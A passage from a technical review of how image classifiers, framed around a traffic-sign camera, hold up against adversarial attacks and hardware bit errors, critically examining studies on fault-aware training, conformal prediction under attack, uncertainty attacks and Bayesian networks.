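The attack stage uses a method called bit plane feature consistency, which needs no adversarial examples. It adds a little random noise to each pixel and sets the lowest k bits to zero. With k = 3, a pixel of 157 might become 158 after the noise and 152 after the rounding. Training then minimises

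$$L(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x)-g(x_q)\rVert^2$$

where x_q is the coarser image, g gives the network's scores before they become probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns to give the same scores when fine detail is missing, on the reasoning that attacks hide in that detail. A small change can still cross a rounding boundary, though. Raising a pixel from 159 to 160 changes its rounded value from 152 to 160.

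Before the fault stage, Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues decide which layers to protect. They keep a running average of the size of each layer's gradient:

$$m_t = \beta\,\lVert\nabla_l L\rVert + (1-\beta)\,m_{t-1}$$

With β = 0.1, an average of 2 becomes 2.1 after a new gradient of 3. Layers with high averages count as critical, and their weights stay fixed during further training. Training then flips random bits in the other layers and penalises any difference between the outputs of the intact and damaged networks.

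In the last stage, they quantise the weights, using a binary search to find a number of bits that meets set targets for accuracy and fault tolerance. They store the top bits three times and take the majority value. They also use only non-negative integers, which removes the sign bit, but this gives little protection by itself because flipping the top bit still moves a weight by half the range.

They compared the finished networks with quantised versions of the original ones. The table gives accuracy under PGD and at the highest bit error rate tested for each network:

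| Network and dataset | ε | PGD, original | PGD, RESQ | Bit errors, original | Bit errors, RESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 12.68% | 31.01% | 9.99% | 74.71% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 12.28% | 27.57% | 10.01% | 13.95% |
| EfficientNet-B0, German traffic signs | 0.001 | 46.57% | 83.55% | 86.17% | 93.68% |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 28.03% | 27.52% | 44.50% | 62.46% |

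The highest bit error rate was 1% for ResNet-18 and 0.5% for Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from chance level to three quarters, and its resistance to PGD attacks also improved.

Keeping three copies of the top bits would help any network, but Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues did not do this for the original network. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the extra copies.

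The attack results are harder to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels out of 255, three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. An effective attack of that size should push an unprotected network well below the 10% accuracy of random guessing, because it is designed to cause wrong answers. The original ResNet-18 still had 12.68% accuracy, which suggests that the attack was weak. The tests also did not include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and might, for example, look for changes that survive the rounding.

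The attack on the traffic-sign network used an ε of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues chose smaller attacks for EfficientNet and Swin-Tiny because they consider these networks more resilient, but the results suggest the opposite. An ε of 0.0005 was enough to cut the original Swin-Tiny's accuracy from 72.07% to 28.03%. RESQ slightly lowered its accuracy under PGD, but raised it by about a point under a single-step attack. The sign classifier's manufacturer can't conclude from this experiment that RESQ would help against stickers.

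The reported accuracies of undamaged networks on clean images are also inconsistent. For ResNet-18, one table gives 92.82% for the original network and 91.69% for the final one, and another reverses them, although its original is the quantised version. For VGG-11, the final network's accuracy with bit errors (91.21%) is higher than either figure reported without them (89.83% and 90.02%). These discrepancies are too small to account for the main ResNet-18 results. Swin-Tiny's loss of clean accuracy, from 85.30% to 73.12% over the stages, is a bigger concern. Much of that loss may be due to quantisation, because the quantised original reached only 72.07%.

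RESQ probably takes little compute to train, because bit plane consistency and fault-aware training each need about two passes per batch. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues used a GTX 1050 Ti, a modest consumer graphics card, but did not report training times.

### Simultaneous, alternating and sequential training

Adversarial weight perturbation trains against both kinds of change in every update, while RESQ trains against them one after the other. Training could also alternate between attacked images in one batch and bit errors in the next. These batches take 11 and 2 passes respectively, so alternating would average 6.5 passes per batch, but the network would train on half as many batches of each kind and never on a batch with both.

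A toy example with two weights, u and v, shows how later training can erase earlier gains. Suppose the loss under attack is (u−1)² + 0.1(v−1)² and the loss under faults is (u+v−4)². Training against attacks alone leads to u = v = 1, where the fault loss is 4. The next steps could go as follows:

| Next step | u | v | Attack loss | Fault loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train against faults only | 2 | 2 | 1.10 | 0 |
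| Freeze u, then train against faults | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Train against both together | 1.17 | 2.67 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Training against faults alone moves both weights equally and removes much of the protection against attacks. Freezing u, the weight that matters more under attack, prevents most of that damage. Training on both losses together gives the lowest total loss, and alternating between them in small steps would end up close to the same point. Real networks have many minima, so simultaneous training doesn't always find the best one, but sequential training has no built-in mechanism for preserving what the network learned earlier.

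Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues chose separate stages because they believe that the two objectives interfere when trained together, but they present no experiment on this. In their ResNet-18 measurements, the attack stage reduced fault tolerance. The fault stage then restored some of it and also raised accuracy under a single-step attack, so in this case it did not erase the gain from the attack stage.

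The paper is inconsistent about how much fault tolerance was recovered. It reports that the fault-aware ResNet-18 did not fully recover the original network's tolerance, but later describes tolerance as restored to its level before the attack stage and concludes that fault-aware training often improves on that level. The more cautious ResNet-18 statement is safer to rely on because it refers to a specific comparison.

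Freezing may have contributed less than they suggest. Nine of the ten most critical layers they list for ResNet-18 are normalisation layers, which have very few weights, and the other is the first convolution. The ten layers together hold roughly 0.1% of the network's 11 million weights. Unless the threshold also froze many other layers, nearly all the weights could still change during the fault stage. A run without freezing would have shown whether it mattered. A large gradient also shows only that the loss is sensitive to a layer, and that layer may be just as sensitive to faults. If the same layers matter most for both attacks and faults, freezing them protects the earlier gain but leaves the most fragile weights without fault training.

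For a new sign classifier, the best first attempt is probably to train against attacks from the start and gradually introduce bit errors on the same attacked images. Adding adversarial weight perturbation would raise the total from 12 passes to 13. Anyone fine-tuning an existing network should keep training on attacked images. Freezing layers adds little computation and is worth testing, but it is not a substitute for this training.

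The finished network should also be tested under attack while its weights are damaged, because RESQ's separate tests can't show whether protection against one problem still works when the other is present. Dangarikar and Merkel tested both at once on their small digit classifier. With 40% of the weights stuck at zero, accuracy under PGD fell from 91.17% to 60.47%. When they first pruned 40% of the weights and retrained, the same share of faults among the remaining weights reduced accuracy only from 91.26% to 81.07%. But with 80% pruned, accuracy under the same conditions was 54.82%, and results varied widely between runs, so the benefit of moderate pruning is uncertain.

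### Analog in-memory chips

On analog chips, training for hardware errors can improve resistance to attacks even without adversarial examples. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, using a real chip that stores weights in phase-change memory. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise in its weights, as is usual for such chips. The retrained network resisted three types of attack better than the original even when run in accurate software, and it resisted them better still on the chip. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) report a similar benefit for another analog technology in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*.

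The chip's extra protection came with a drop of about four points in clean accuracy, to 84.31%. In simulations, Lammie and colleagues adjusted different kinds of noise until each reduced accuracy by five points. At those levels, noise added to a layer's output gave more protection than noise in the weights. Noise that changed with every calculation gave no more protection than noise fixed when the chip was programmed.

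They also gave the attacker full access to the chip. The attacker sent inputs through each layer, measured the outputs, and worked out the weights the chip was actually using. Attacks built this way were more effective than those built on a software model of the chip, but less effective than comparable attacks on digital hardware. This result is more favourable than that of the earlier simulations cited by Tao and colleagues, where access to the hardware removed much of the benefit. An attacker could probably do better by averaging over many runs to cancel the noise that varies between them.

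These networks had no adversarial training, which Lammie and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for practical use. Tao and colleagues combined adversarial training with simulated analog hardware and found that the hardware's errors can replace some of the adversarial training. A network trained against weaker attacks sometimes matched the robust accuracy of one trained against stronger attacks, and kept a higher clean accuracy. This advantage, too, might disappear if the attacker had the chip. *Adversarial training*, a University of Tokyo laboratory web page, describes also injecting the memory's variation into the network.

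Analog results are only a loose guide to the camera's digital memory, because a digital chip with fixed bit errors gives the same output every time for a given input. An attacker who buys one camera can compute attacks against its exact weights. Other cameras would have different errors, so an attack tuned to one might work less well on another. But stickers designed to fool the undamaged network are likely to fool most of its slightly damaged copies too.

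## Do adversarial training and uncertainty quantification help each other?

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for images like the calibration images, so calibrating on clean images gives no guarantee for attacked ones. Suppose the manufacturer calibrates an ordinarily trained sign classifier on clean photographs, and most of the resulting prediction sets contain one label. If an attack makes the top label wrong almost every time, those sets will nearly always miss the true label. Calibrating on attacked images restores the coverage, as long as new images face the same attack, but it also makes the sets larger. Whether they stay small enough to be useful depends mostly on how the network was trained.

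### Conformal sets under attack

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked both the calibration and the test images with 100-step PGD at an ε of 8, aiming for 90% coverage. With ordinarily trained networks, coverage held, but the prediction sets contained nearly all ten labels on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same networks' sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels. The attack pushes the true label so far down the ranking that only a very loose threshold includes it, and that threshold also includes almost every other label.

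Adversarial training makes the sets much smaller. Liu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES and with MART, a variant that reweights the loss. They used four datasets, including Caltech-256 (everyday objects in 257 classes) and CUB-200 (200 species of bird). Under AutoAttack, they found:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, standard | TRADES | MART | Set size, standard | TRADES | MART |
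|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.75% | 50.52% | 48.66% | 2.54 | 2.49 | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.89% | 26.31% | 27.41% | 14.29 | 12.22 | 15.26 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.41% | 43.69% | 44.61% | 23.73 | 22.82 | 28.89 |
| CUB-200 | 23.34% | 22.30% | 24.01% | 17.75 | 22.29 | 25.01 |

MART raised robust accuracy and enlarged the prediction sets on all four datasets. The result for TRADES is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Under AutoAttack, TRADES enlarged the sets only on CUB-200, where it also lowered robust accuracy. Under 100-step PGD, it enlarged the sets on every dataset, including from 23.79 labels to 27.60 on CIFAR-100 and from 37.37 to 52.18 on CUB-200, but the increase on Caltech-256, from 43.20 to 44.80, is within the variation between runs.

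The sets were larger under PGD than under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack lowers accuracy more. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard implementation leaves an image unchanged if it can't make the network misclassify it, while PGD reduces confidence in every image. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. On CIFAR-100 it gave almost the same set size as PGD, 23.82 labels for standard adversarial training.

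Accuracy and set size can rise together because of how these sets are built. Liu and colleagues mainly used adaptive prediction sets, which rank the labels by probability and add them from the top until the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.92 produces a set with one label. A network that gives "stop" 0.55 and nine other signs 0.05 each produces a set with eight, even though both networks are right about the top label. TRADES and MART produced flatter probabilities than standard adversarial training, so their sets were larger.

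### Training for smaller sets

Liu and colleagues propose two changes to the loss, which can be used separately or together. One adds a penalty of 0.3 times the entropy, which discourages flat probabilities. The other gives each training image a weight that depends on where its true label ranks among the network's predictions:

$$w(r) = 1 + \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}\; r^{\,a-1}(1-r)^{\,b-1}$$

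Here r is the rank of the true label, counted from 0 and divided by the number of classes, and the fraction with the gamma functions Γ is a constant set by a and b. With a = 1.1, b = 5 and 100 classes, an image has a weight of 1 if its true label ranks first, about 4.8 if it ranks second or sixth, and 1.4 if it ranks 51st. Training therefore concentrates on images whose true label ranks close to the top but not first, since those with the label at the top need little help and those with it near the bottom may be too hard to learn. Concentrating on the hardest images instead made the prediction sets larger, averaging 27.24 labels on CIFAR-100 compared with 23.79 for standard adversarial training.

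Under AutoAttack, the rank weighting reduced the sets from 14.29 labels to 11.61 on CIFAR-100 and from 23.73 to 18.54 on Caltech-256. Under PGD, it reduced the CIFAR-100 sets only from 23.79 to 22.64 and did not reduce the CIFAR-10 sets. The weighting also lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, from 50.17% to 47.50%. Combining TRADES with the entropy penalty shrank the Caltech-256 sets more, from 22.82 labels to 15.03 under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy fell from 69.57% to 57.17%.

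Neither change needs extra passes, so trying both on the sign classifier would take little extra compute. But they can't keep the sets small under every attack. With standard adversarial training on Caltech-256, the average set size grew from 22 labels at an ε of 4 to 43 at 8, 79 at 12 and 137 at 16.

### Does adversarial training shrink the sets or enlarge them?

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that adversarial training makes prediction sets smaller. This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the two papers mostly make different comparisons:

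| | Liu and colleagues | Qian and Xing |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | TRADES and MART against standard adversarial training | Adversarial training against ordinary training |
| Attack on test images | 100-step PGD or AutoAttack | One step |
| Score | Adaptive prediction sets | 1 minus the label's probability |
| CIFAR-10 set size under attack, ordinary training | Nearly 10 | 7.97 |
| CIFAR-10 set size under attack, adversarial training | 3.10 (PGD) | 2.71 |

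In the comparisons that the papers have in common, adversarial training greatly reduces the size of prediction sets under attack. The score function probably explains some of the remaining difference between their results, since a score based on a single label's probability is less sensitive to how the rest of the probability is spread across the other labels.

On clean images, however, Liu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training raised the average set size from 1.03 labels to 1.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.39 to 6.19 on CIFAR-100. With TRADES, the averages were 1.72 and 8.17. Some of the increase on CIFAR-10 reflects excess coverage, since coverage with standard adversarial training was 97.4% against a target of 90%. Qian and Xing have no comparable figures because the weakest attack they tested had an ε of 2. Most signs the camera sees will have no stickers on them, and for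 those signs adversarial training makes the prediction sets less informative.

Qian and Xing also studied what happens when the attack during calibration differs in strength from the attack in use. They calibrated vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack at an ε of 8, then varied the strength of the test attack:

| ε in training | Coverage at ε of 2 | Coverage at ε of 8 | Coverage at ε of 14 | Set size at ε of 8 |
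|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 92.98% | 89.30% | 85.19% | 7.97 |
| 4 | 93.65% | 90.73% | 86.12% | 4.38 |
| 8 | 91.30% | 91.43% | 89.92% | 2.71 |
| 12 | 70.71% | 89.95% | 91.96% | 1.11 |
| 16 | 67.15% | 90.30% | 94.13% | 1.46 |

In the first two rows, coverage falls gradually as the attack becomes stronger, as their theory predicts. The network trained at an ε of 8 kept its coverage between 89.9% and 91.7% at every strength tested. This is useful to a manufacturer who doesn't know how strong an attack to expect.

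The last two rows are probably a symptom of catastrophic overfitting, because coverage should not fall to 71% when the attack gets weaker. Qian and Xing used one-step attacks in both training and testing, and training with them can cause this failure. The set size of 1.11 at 90% coverage supports this explanation, since it requires the network to rank the true label first for at least 69% of the attacked images, close to the best accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack. A multi-step attack would very likely break these two networks, so the set sizes for an ε of 4 or 8 are better evidence.

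Their theoretical argument assumes that the network spreads its remaining probability evenly at random over the wrong labels. The expected number of wrong labels in a set is then at most

$$(K-1)\left(1-\frac{1-Q}{1-P}\right)^{K-2}$$

for K classes, where P is the probability of the true label and 1−Q is the lowest probability that gets a label into the set. With ten classes, the limit is 1.5 wrong labels if the fraction is 0.2, and 0.15 if it is 0.4. Adversarial training raises P for attacked images and allows a stricter threshold, so the fraction rises and the sets shrink. The paper has both steps the wrong way round. It gives the fraction as smaller after adversarial training and the limit as increasing with the fraction, and the two errors cancel out. The assumption is also doubtful for traffic signs, since a network that mistakes a 30 sign is far more likely to choose another speed limit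 than a stop sign.

### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker might change only the model's confidence and leave the predicted label alone. Making clear signs look doubtful could give the driver too many warnings, and making an unfamiliar sign look familiar could suppress a warning the driver needs. Robust accuracy doesn't measure resistance to these attacks, because they need not change the label.

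Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) review several earlier uncertainty attacks in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. Galil and El-Yaniv lowered the confidence of correct predictions and raised that of wrong ones, without changing any predicted labels. Zeng and colleagues made models treat images from outside the training classes as familiar. Obadinma and colleagues attacked calibration and proposed adversarial training against their own attacks as a defence.

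To cover all these aims at once, Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move the entropy H of the predicted probabilities f in either direction:

$$\text{span}(x) = H\big(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - H\big(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big)$$

The change δ↑ maximizes the network's uncertainty, measured by entropy, within the limit ε, and δ↓ minimizes it. With ten classes, entropy can range from 0 to 2.30. They tested 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, using 150 PGD steps at an ε of 8. The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network whose gradients were too unreliable for this kind of attack.

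A narrow span is not always a good sign, because a network with low confidence on every input leaves an attacker little room to lower it further. The network with the span of 0.34 had a clean accuracy of about 86% but an average confidence of about 47%. Ledda and colleagues included no undefended networks, so their results can't show how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training. They cite their own earlier work on undefended networks, in which a small attack could make predictions on unfamiliar images look more certain than those on any familiar image.

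Their tests on unfamiliar images are closer to the case of the unknown roadworks sign. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten classes that the networks had never seen, then checked whether the unfamiliar images had higher entropy. For six networks, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 without an attack. When an attack made predictions on the unfamiliar images look certain, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks and to 0.35 for the sixth. The sixth network had 63.9% robust accuracy, so respectable robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that entropy will reliably flag unfamiliar images. Even without an attack, AUROC was only 0.60 for one network when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

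All these results use entropy calculated from one network's probabilities. Ledda and colleagues left disagreement between several networks to future work because robust Bayesian models are hard to find.

### Why robust networks are underconfident

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Ledda and colleagues found the opposite after adversarial training, using a signed version of calibration error that keeps track of direction. In their results, positive values mean that accuracy exceeds confidence (the formula in the paper has the sign reversed). On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and seven of the eight ImageNet networks had positive values, averaging about 0.19 and 0.12 over all the networks in each group. Attacks on confidence moved these values considerably:

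| Network | Clean images | Attack lowers confidence | Attack raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (span 0.34) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Swin-L transformer, ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 trained with single-step attacks, ImageNet | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.28 |

The second network stayed underconfident even when the attacker tried to make it overconfident. The last network was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, but under attack its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 points. Good calibration on clean images is therefore weak evidence of good calibration under attack.

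Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a two-class model. Suppose that images like x belong to class A with probability z, and that the network gives A a probability of α. An attacker can always take β away from the probability of the correct label. The average loss is then

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1). Without an attacker, β is 0 and the best answer is z, which is perfectly calibrated. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the best answer drops to 0.74. The attacker can then reduce the correct label's probability to 0.54 for class A and 0.06 for class B, which have the same nine-to-one ratio as the classes.

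This model assumes that some images are ambiguous. If every image of a stop sign is clearly a stop sign, z is 1 and the second term vanishes. The loss then keeps falling as confidence rises, so the formula no longer gives the best answer. The model also treats β as fixed, although training changes how much an attacker can achieve.

A simpler explanation may account for more of the underconfidence. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images, which it might classify correctly only half the time, so a confidence of about 0.5 is appropriate for them. Clean images lie very close to attacked ones, and a network trained to change its output little between the two will have only slightly higher confidence on clean images, which is too low for its 85% or 90% accuracy on them.

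The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T below 1 makes the network more confident without changing any predicted labels. In the two-class example, a T of 0.48 raises 0.74 back to 0.9. But if an attack makes the network give a wrong label 0.74, the same correction raises that to 0.9. A manufacturer who corrects the sign classifier's confidence for clean images therefore also makes its mistakes under attack more confident. One temperature can't suit both clean and attacked images, so calibration tests should include both.

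### Are Bayesian networks robust by themselves?

Some researchers have claimed that uncertainty methods provide robustness without adversarial training. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that, with unlimited data, a Bayesian network's gradients cancel out when averaged over the posterior, the distribution from which it draws its weights. Gradient-based attacks would have no direction to follow. In their MNIST experiments, accuracy was above 93% under attack, which appeared to confirm this.

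In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) corrected the published code and repeated the tests. One set of networks used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that is the usual reference standard for sampling the posterior. The other used variational inference, a faster approximation.

| Bayesian network on MNIST | Attack | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
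| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40-step PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | 40-step PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

They found three problems. The first was that the code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of using the gradient of the loss for their average prediction. Suppose one sampled network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another, already fooled, gives it 0.01. The slope of −log p has size 1/p, so the fooled network's probability counts 90 times as much in the averaged gradient. The attack therefore focuses on lowering a probability that is already near zero, when it needs to fool the other network.

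The code also applied softmax twice. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and applying it again flattens the loss that the attack is trying to increase. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23. Very large scores also caused numerical errors that set many gradients to exactly zero. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory for unlimited data, but they note that it doesn't seem to explain the experimental results.

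They then trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked the average prediction of ten posterior samples at each step. On CIFAR-10, with the same 18-layer architecture throughout and an ε of 8, they measured:

| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference on weights | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
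| Variational inference on functions | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Someone who looked only at the one-step column could conclude that a Bayesian network almost doubles robustness. Under PGD, the advantage disappears.

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported that Bayesian networks without adversarial training were significantly more robust than ordinary networks. However, they computed their attacks against an ordinary network. The result therefore shows that attacks don't transfer perfectly from one network to another, but not how well a Bayesian network resists an attacker with direct access to it.

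A Bayesian network might still be useful if attacks made it uncertain, because the camera could then reject the image. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Rejecting images at random would score about 50%, and a perfect detector would score 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks scored between 20% and 23% under PGD because they were more certain about the attacked images than the clean ones, even though PGD did not target uncertainty. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network did better on MNIST, scoring 63%, or 60% when the attack also targeted uncertainty.

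Detecting unfamiliar images failed in a similar way. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers and attacked only the house numbers, so that the network would appear certain about them. The detection score fell to about 15%, close to the lowest possible value of 12.5%. In tests by Ledda and colleagues, adversarially trained networks usually kept some ability to recognise unfamiliar images under attack. The measures differ, but the two studies suggest that a dependable warning about unfamiliar signs needs adversarial training.

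### Adding adversarial training to Bayesian networks and ensembles

*Adv-BNN* (2018) combined the two methods by training the distribution of weights on attacked images. It reported about 14% higher accuracy than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, under PGD with an ε of about 9. This is encouraging, but the random weights of a Bayesian network add noise to the attacker's gradients, so some of the gain may come from a weaker attack unless the attack averages over enough draws of the weights. The recommendations of Feng and colleagues would be a good basis for repeating the comparison. They include attacking the loss of the average prediction, checking that gradients don't vanish, and trying AutoAttack if PGD fails.

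Feng and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, but their results give little reason to expect an ordinary ensemble to resist attack. A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network also averages predictions over different sets of weights, and its accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.26% to 0.57% under PGD. An attacker can calculate the gradient of an ensemble's average prediction just as easily as that of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks should keep most of its members' robustness, because an attacker who can't fool the members individually will usually struggle to fool their average.

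Calibration is a possible source of conflict. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the members' average confidence is 0.65, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.55. This reduction helps with ordinary overconfident networks. Adversarially trained networks, however, are already underconfident, and averaging usually raises accuracy while lowering confidence further. If all five members of the camera's ensemble had 86% accuracy and 47% confidence, the ensemble would be more accurate than its members but at most 47% confident. Temperature scaling should therefore come after averaging, and a temperature fitted to a single network would be wrong for the ensemble.

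The ensemble members' disagreement might also become less informative, because training them all to resist the same attacks could make them rely on similar features and agree more often, including on unfamiliar signs. A direct test would compare the disagreement of ordinary and adversarially trained ensembles on the same unfamiliar images, with and without an attack.

### Extending the conformal guarantee to attacked images

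Calibrating on attacked images protects only against the attack used in calibration. Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach as randomly smoothed conformal prediction, which averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the image. Averaging stops the score from changing abruptly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the total change to the image is at most r (measured as in the earlier smoothing bound), then an average score of s can rise to at most

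$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s) + r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is enough to raise the threshold by the same rule. With pixel values from 0 to 1, take r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, so that r/σ is 0.5. A threshold of 0.60 then becomes 0.77. Using 1 minus the label's probability as the score, a label now enters the set with an average probability of 0.23 instead of 0.40. The sets grow, but they keep their coverage under any attack of that size.

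The average over a limited number of copies is only an estimate, and the guarantee has to allow for its error. With n copies and 99.9% confidence, a standard bound on that error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{2n}}$$

This is 0.19 for 100 copies and 0.02 for 10,000, which raises the threshold from 0.77 to 0.96 and 0.79 respectively, before allowing for errors in the calibration scores. With 100 copies, any label with an average probability of at least 0.04 would enter the set, so the early methods needed many copies to keep the sets reasonably small.

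Later methods need far fewer noisy copies of each image. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number from about 10,000 to about 150 on CIFAR-10. Their method records only whether the label's score passes a threshold for each noisy copy, and a single calculation then covers all the images. *One Sample Is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number to one.

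The single-copy method applies the safety margin to the coverage instead of the individual scores. If sets built from one noisy copy of each clean image have coverage c, an attack of size r can lower coverage to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). For 90% coverage under attack with r/σ = 0.5, the manufacturer would calibrate for 96.3% coverage on clean images with added noise. The guarantee holds on average over images and noise. On the microcontroller that takes 95 ms per pass, 10,000 copies would take almost 16 minutes per image and 150 would take about 14 seconds. One copy takes no longer than an ordinary prediction, which makes this form of smoothing practical for the camera.

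Fewer copies don't make the guarantee cover stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies of robust conformal prediction used an r of 0.125 on CIFAR images, while tests of adversarial defences commonly use 0.5. An attack that changes every pixel by 8 brightness levels is much larger still. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total change can reach

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

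With σ at 0.25, r/σ is about 7, and prediction sets would have to include almost every label to satisfy the guarantee. Raising σ to 1.74 would reduce the ratio to 1, but noise that strong exceeds the whole range from black to white and would make the sign unrecognisable. In preliminary trials by Qian and Xing, randomly smoothed conformal prediction did not maintain its coverage on CIFAR-100 under attacks with an ε of 8. For attacks that large, the manufacturer has to rely on adversarial training and calibration on attacked images, which give no guarantee against other kinds of attack.

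## Are uncertainty estimates still reliable on faulty hardware?

A hardware fault can break the conformal guarantee by changing the network, just as an attack can by changing the images. The manufacturer calibrates the sign classifier on a healthy chip, but the car may later run it with damaged weights. The camera then calculates its confidence from the damaged network's outputs, and that confidence may not fall when the outputs are wrong.

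### Wrong and confident

Suppose the last layer gives "stop" a score of 4, "yield" a score of 1 and "no entry" a score of 0. Softmax turns these into a probability of 94% for "stop". Each score includes a bias, a constant that the network adds for that label. If the chip stores biases as 8-bit integers in steps of 0.1, a bias of 0.5 for "yield" is stored as 5. Flipping the second bit from the top adds 64 to the integer and 6.4 to the score. "Yield" now has a score of 7.4 and a probability of 97%. The same error affects every image, so the camera will mistake many other signs for yield signs, often with high confidence.

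Other faults lower confidence. A fault that halves the three original scores leaves "stop" in first place, but with only 74% confidence. Averaging confidence over many faults can therefore hide the faults that cause confident errors, so a test should count those errors separately.

Monte Carlo dropout gives no protection against the damaged bias, because every pass uses that bias. If dropout varies the score for "stop" between 3 and 5 while the other scores stay the same, "yield" still gets a probability between 92% and 99% in every pass. An ensemble whose members are stored separately does better, as in the earlier example with one damaged member out of five, where the label stays right and the confidence drops.

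These worked examples don't show how often each case occurs. Fault-injection studies usually report accuracy, and it is hard to find any that measure the calibration of Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout or ensembles before and after a fault.

One experiment on a language model suggests that counting wrong answers misses most of the changes hardware faults cause in its output. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a medical model with 8 billion weights on 43 exam questions that it normally answered correctly. The experimenters flipped single bits in an accumulator, the register that adds up products. Flips in the lowest 24 bits had no effect. Flips in the top eight changed the chosen answer in 5.8% of 86 trials and the generated text in 84.9%. The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether the model became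 less certain when its text changed.

### Conformal coverage on a faulty chip

The conformal example in the first section had a target of 80% coverage and a threshold of 0.60, where each score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Suppose the camera classifies ten new signs on a healthy chip, and then the same ten on a chip with bit errors:

| Sign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
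|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, healthy chip | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Score, faulty chip | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

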